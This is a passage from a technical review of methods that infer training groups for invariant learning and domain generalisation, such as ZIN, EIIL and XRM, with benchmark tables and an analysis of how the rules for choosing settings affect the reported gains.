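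ZIN also beat IRM, whose groups were decades that Lin and colleagues chose by hand. Giving EIIL the year as an ordinary input made it slightly worse. Doing the same for HRM lowered its average error from 0.462 to 0.422 but raised its worst error from 0.572 to 0.587. An auxiliary variable helps mainly by limiting what the inferred groups can depend on.

The second experiment uses CelebA, with smiling as the label and the person's sex as the spurious feature. ZIN could use up to seven other annotations as auxiliary variables: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. Its worst-case accuracy rose with the number it had:

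| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one variable | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four variables | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven variables | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| GroupDRO with the true groups | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| IRM with the true groups | 78.4% | 75.0% |

With a single annotation, ZIN gave the same result as ERM, presumably because one annotation reveals too little about a person's sex. Several together act as a proxy for sex, and with all seven, ZIN closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and IRM.

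However, some of the seven variables may break ZIN's conditions. Smiling raises the cheeks, so annotators may be more likely to mark a smiling person as having high cheekbones, which would make that annotation partly an effect of the label. Adding more variables increases the chance of including an unsuitable one.

In the third experiment, a model learns to classify land cover from satellite measurements taken outside Africa and is tested in Africa. Accuracy in Africa was 58.3% for ERM, 64.8% for EIIL, 62.5% for ZIN with climate variables, and 66.1% for ZIN with latitude and longitude. Climate helps to predict the label, which breaks ZIN's conditions. Adding climate to ERM's inputs raised accuracy in regions seen in training from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered it in Africa to 54.8%, so the relation between climate and land cover does not carry over well there.

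EIIL came within 1.3 points of the best version of ZIN. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model happened to rely on spurious features here. No information available before testing on Africa would have distinguished this success from EIIL's failure on house prices.

### How much the choice of settings hides

EIIL and similar methods require choosing a reference model, a penalty strength and when to stop training. Accuracy on held-out images from the training mixture is a poor guide to these choices because using the spurious feature raises it, as in the 10,000-image example. Researchers therefore often use validation images with group labels and pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy.

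Creager and colleagues did this for every method on the online comments. On other datasets, they reused settings that earlier researchers had found with some validation data, and they call the results an optimistic view of what invariant learning can do.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed partly to measure this effect. They compared three rules for choosing settings. The table gives test accuracy for plain ERM:

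| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured MNIST | Rotated digits | Wildlife camera photographs | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training groups | 52.0% | 98.0% | 47.2% | 67.0% |
| Each training group held out in turn | 34.2% | 98.0% | 46.2% | 63.8% |
| Images from the test group | 58.5% | 98.1% | 52.7% | 68.9% |

Changing only the rule for choosing settings shifts ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST by 24 points. A new method could therefore appear to improve on ERM by that much simply because its settings were tuned on test data. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the same rule to nine methods, ERM performed as well as the best of them. They concluded that a rule for choosing settings is an integral part of any method.

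DomainBed recommends that researchers who tune on the test group disclose it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that the models with the highest validation accuracy often do badly at test time, and attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

For inferred groups, the most useful comparison is between the same method tuned with and without group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues collected such results, mostly from earlier papers. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy with group-labelled validation data, then without:

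| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair colour) | MNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.7% → 64.5% | 77.8% → 41.7% | 70.0% → 64.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% → 71.2% | 81.1% → 48.3% | 72.6% → 65.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% → 75.0% | 77.2% → 53.0% | 70.2% → 57.3% |
| ERM, without group labels | 70.4% | 63.3% | 70.7% |

Without the labels used for tuning, EIIL is worse than ERM on all three datasets, and JTT is about level with ERM on Waterbirds and worse on the other two. The figures come from different training protocols, but that can't explain drops of 30 points or more on CelebA. Most of the published advantage of these methods depends on the tuning labels.

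Pezeshki and colleagues add that anyone who has such a validation set could simply use it for deep feature reweighting.

### Tuning on the worst class

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They found that existing algorithms improve worst-group accuracy only for certain kinds of shift. They also found that choosing the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst class works surprisingly well and needs no group labels.

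Results from Pezeshki and colleagues are consistent with this. When group labels were missing, they used the classes as groups for tuning. ERM's worst-group accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, was 61.9% with classes, slightly below the 63.2% with human group labels.

Worst-class accuracy probably works as a criterion on these benchmarks partly because many of them have imbalanced classes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found class imbalance in seven of their 12 datasets and spurious correlations in four. When a rare class is the main difficulty, worst-class accuracy directly measures how well a model handles it.

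Some validation sets already contain the shift. The standard Waterbirds validation set shows each class about equally often on land and water, so a model that uses only the background gets about 50% of each class right, and the criterion rejects it. The same model would get 95% of each class right on validation images with the same mix as the training set.

The criterion can thus miss a spurious feature when the validation data come from the training mixture, as they usually do when nobody knows which groups matter. On the 10,000 images, the colour predictor gets 85% of each class right and the shape predictor 75%, so the criterion selects the colour predictor. Classes also work much less well as training groups. On CelebA, GroupDRO reached 67.8% with the classes as groups and 88.7% with the true groups.

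Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy trades off against worst-case precision, the precision of the class where precision is lowest. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. A model that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a precision of 76%. A model that catches 85% and wrongly flags 12% raises accuracy on the worst class from 60% to 85%, but its precision is 27%, so most of the people it flags are healthy.

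### XRM, step by step

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, infers groups for the validation data as well as the training data. Tuning can then use inferred groups throughout. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training examples at random into two halves, and train one of two identical networks (the "twins") on each half.
2. At every training step, have each twin also predict the labels of the half that it does not train on.
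3. Where such a prediction is confident and wrong, often replace the example's label with the predicted one. The other twin then trains on the replaced label.
4. Repeat this for different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the twins for which the most labels have changed by the end.
5. Put each training and validation example in the "mistake" group if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the "no mistake" group otherwise.
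6. Combine these two groups with the classes, then train and tune a method such as GroupDRO on the result.

For $C$ classes, the probability of replacing a label in step 3 is

$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{C}\Big)\frac{C}{C-1},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the twin gives to its predicted class. With two classes, a prediction at 0.95 replaces the label 90% of the time, and one at 0.5 never does. Untrained twins therefore change few labels.

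Training twin networks on separate parts of the data addresses the memorisation that forces EIIL to stop its reference model early. A network can memorise a photograph of a waterbird in a forest only if it trains on that image. The other twin has not seen the photograph, so it is likely to predict "landbird" if it relies on the background.

Replacing labels strengthens this reliance. Training on the photograph with the label "landbird" teaches the first twin to associate forests with landbirds, which makes its mistakes on the other half more confident. Pezeshki and colleagues expect that without this step, each twin would classify roughly half of the rare images correctly, which would spread those images across both inferred groups. In an ablation, they found that both the split and the label changes are essential.

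On Waterbirds, the share of changed labels correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy, which supports the rule in step 4. One run took 10 minutes, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split, a competing method, on the same hardware. With GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy without any human group labels was:

| Dataset | Classes as groups | XRM groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
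| CelebA | 67.8% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| MNLI | 68.9% | 72.8% | 75.3% |
| Online comments | 65.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Average | 68.5% | 79.4% | 81.4% |

The last column is the oracle. XRM recovers most, but not quite all, of the benefit of human labels. The paper's text gives averages of 80.4% and 80.6%, which match the tables of an earlier version. The gap in the final version's tables is larger, at two points. The text also names JTT, at 58.9%, as the next-best method without group labels, but the table lists BAM at 79.8%, slightly above XRM.

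Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM on five DomainBed datasets, using CORAL, a method that aligns feature statistics across groups. Average accuracy was 61.1% for ERM, 62.8% for CORAL with XRM's groups and 64.2% for CORAL with human groups, so XRM's groups gave about half the gain of human groups. Most of the gap between the two kinds of groups came from DomainNet, where accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's groups and 42.0% with human groups.

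XRM doesn't need group labels, but it still assumes that the invariant feature is more complex than the spurious one. In tests on four versions of Coloured MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM works when this assumption holds, and that ERM is the better choice when the invariant feature is simpler. The training data alone are not enough to tell which case applies, as with Lin and colleagues' mirrored dataset.

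The rule of maximising changed labels can also select the wrong settings. On the 10,000 images, twins that relied fully on colour would change the 1,500 labels that colour contradicts, while twins that relied on shape would change 2,500. The rule would therefore select the twins that relied on shape, and the resulting groups would make shape look unstable. This matters only if some settings produce twins that rely on shape. Mislabelled examples are another risk, since a method called CrossSplit uses the same signal, a confident mistake on held-out data, to identify wrong labels.

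Garg and colleagues also build their classification tree without group labels. They add a split only if accuracy on the worst branch stays within sampling error of its best value so far. If that best is 90% and the worst branch has 100 validation images, the tolerance is about 6 points. This keeps chance variation from stopping the splitting, but the test can then miss a real decline when branches are small.

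### Checks before trusting a partition

No check can prove that a partition separates the data by a spurious feature. Several can reveal a bad one.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, published a set of such checks in October. They work with industrial sensor data and penalise the variance of the loss across groups, as V-REx does. Their probe uses mutual information, measured in nats, and has three parts:

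- **Can the inputs predict the group?** The mutual information between the group and the most informative single input must be at least 0.05 nats. For comparison, knowing everything about two equal groups is worth 0.69 nats.
- **Does the group encode the label?** The probe measures the mutual information between group and label.
- **Do the inputs explain the link to the label?** The probe subtracts the information that the group carries about an ERM model's predictions. A result near zero or below suggests that they do.

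| Dataset | How the groups arise | Best single input | Label | Label minus ERM prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck air-pressure failures | Clusters of a classifier's errors | 0.396 | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| Simulated jet engines | Recorded operating condition | 0.501 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Ageing gas sensors | Recorded batch | 0.591 | 0.132 | −0.003 |
| MetroPT-3 (machine sensors) | Clusters of the inputs | 0.626 | 0.469 | −0.161 |

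All four partitions pass. Cao and colleagues argue that a partition below the 0.05 floor would give the penalty nothing to act on. That fits their setting, where the inputs shift between groups while the relation between input and label stays fixed. It doesn't hold when the relation itself changes. A hand calculation for the 10,000 images, with colour and shape as the only inputs, shows the problem:

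| Partition | Best single input | Label | Label minus ERM prediction | Useful for dropping colour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, weakly |
| Colour agrees or disagrees with label | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, strongly |
| Red or green | 0.69 | 0.27 | −0.42 | No |
| Label 1 or label 0 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.42 | No |

The probe rejects both useful partitions because neither changes how common each colour or shape is. It accepts the useless split into red and green, but correctly rejects the split by label because of the last two measures.

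The check for label encoding is therefore the most broadly useful of the three, and it only requires counting the labels in each group. The 0.469 nats for MetroPT-3 deserve more concern than Cao and colleagues give them. Those groups are clusters of the inputs, so they can't add information about the label beyond the full input, but they may add information beyond the invariant features, which would make good features look unstable.

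Besides balanced labels, Chen and colleagues list a second necessary condition, falsity exposure, which requires each spurious feature's relation to the label to change between the groups. Otherwise the model can keep using that feature. Random halves of the data have balanced labels but fail the second condition, because each feature's relation to the label is nearly the same in both halves.

A partition should also be stable when the search is rerun with a different random seed. EIIL starts from random probabilities and samples its final groups, so two runs will differ somewhat. Comparing the runs requires matching up their groups and correcting for chance agreement. Two unrelated partitions that each put 95% of the examples in one group would agree on about 90.5% of the examples by chance. Agreement between XRM's twins on Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it looks, because each twin trains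 on labels that the other has changed.

Variation between runs of the final model also matters. Cao and colleagues varied the strength of their penalty on the jet-engine data, with one run per value. The error fell from 111.5 with no penalty to 107.6 at the best value, then rose again. They describe this range as four times the variation between seeds. But when they repeated the best setting with five seeds, the error averaged 108.7, with a standard deviation of 0.96. That makes the improvement over no penalty 2.7, or about 2.6 standard deviations if both settings vary equally. On MetroPT-3, the differences between penalty strengths were about as large as the variation between seeds. Single-run ablations, such as the one for IIL in deepfake detection, cannot establish differences this small.

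The number of groups seems to matter less. Lin and colleagues used two groups by default and found that changing the number had little effect on ZIN, on both simulated data and CelebA. Very small groups give noisy loss estimates, so Cao and colleagues merge any group below a minimum size into its nearest neighbour.

A partition cannot compensate for missing data. Park and colleagues removed one of the four combinations of label and colour from a version of Coloured MNIST. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was then 44.1%, even with the true groups. It was 72.7% when all four combinations were present and colour agreed with the label about as often as in the reduced dataset.

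### When the groups are right but invariance costs accuracy

A model can satisfy the invariance rule and still perform worse than one that uses unstable features sensibly. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, studied this in an April paper on outlining organs, vessels and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans. Let $X_s$ be the stable features, $X_u$ the unstable ones and $H_e$ the remaining uncertainty about the label in group $e$. If the unstable features add some information in every group, then

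$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s).$$

The best predictor that uses only stable features is less accurate in each group than the best predictor for that particular group. In the two-bit Coloured MNIST problem, shape alone gives 75% accuracy at test. A model that applies the colour rule from training gets 10%, but someone who knew that colour had reversed could reach 90% by predicting the opposite of what that rule gives.

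Diaz and colleagues took their stable features from anatomix, a network that two of them had earlier helped to develop. It learned from synthetic scans to ignore differences between scanners and imaging methods. A model trained on these features alone did not reliably beat one trained on the scans with strong data augmentation. Their method, MaskGen, supplies both the scan and the stable features, but hides each input channel at random during training so that the model can't rely on the scan alone. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions on validation data, where 100 is perfect:

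| Scans and the shift in the study | Stable features only | Both, nothing hidden | Both, half of the channels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MR angiography | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new contrast phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
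| Prostate, new hospital | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the scan to the stable features helped in five of the six cases, but only reliably when training hid part of the input. Without hiding, the combined model did worse than stable features alone in three cases, and tests that removed the scan showed that the model relied heavily on it. On the final test data, MaskGen scored 67.5 on abdominal organs and 47.8 on brain vessels, against 57.4 and 24.6 for ERM trained on the scans alone. MaskGen gets its information about what is stable not from inferred groups but from the synthetic scans used to train anatomix, whose designers decided in advance which differences in appearance a model should ignore.
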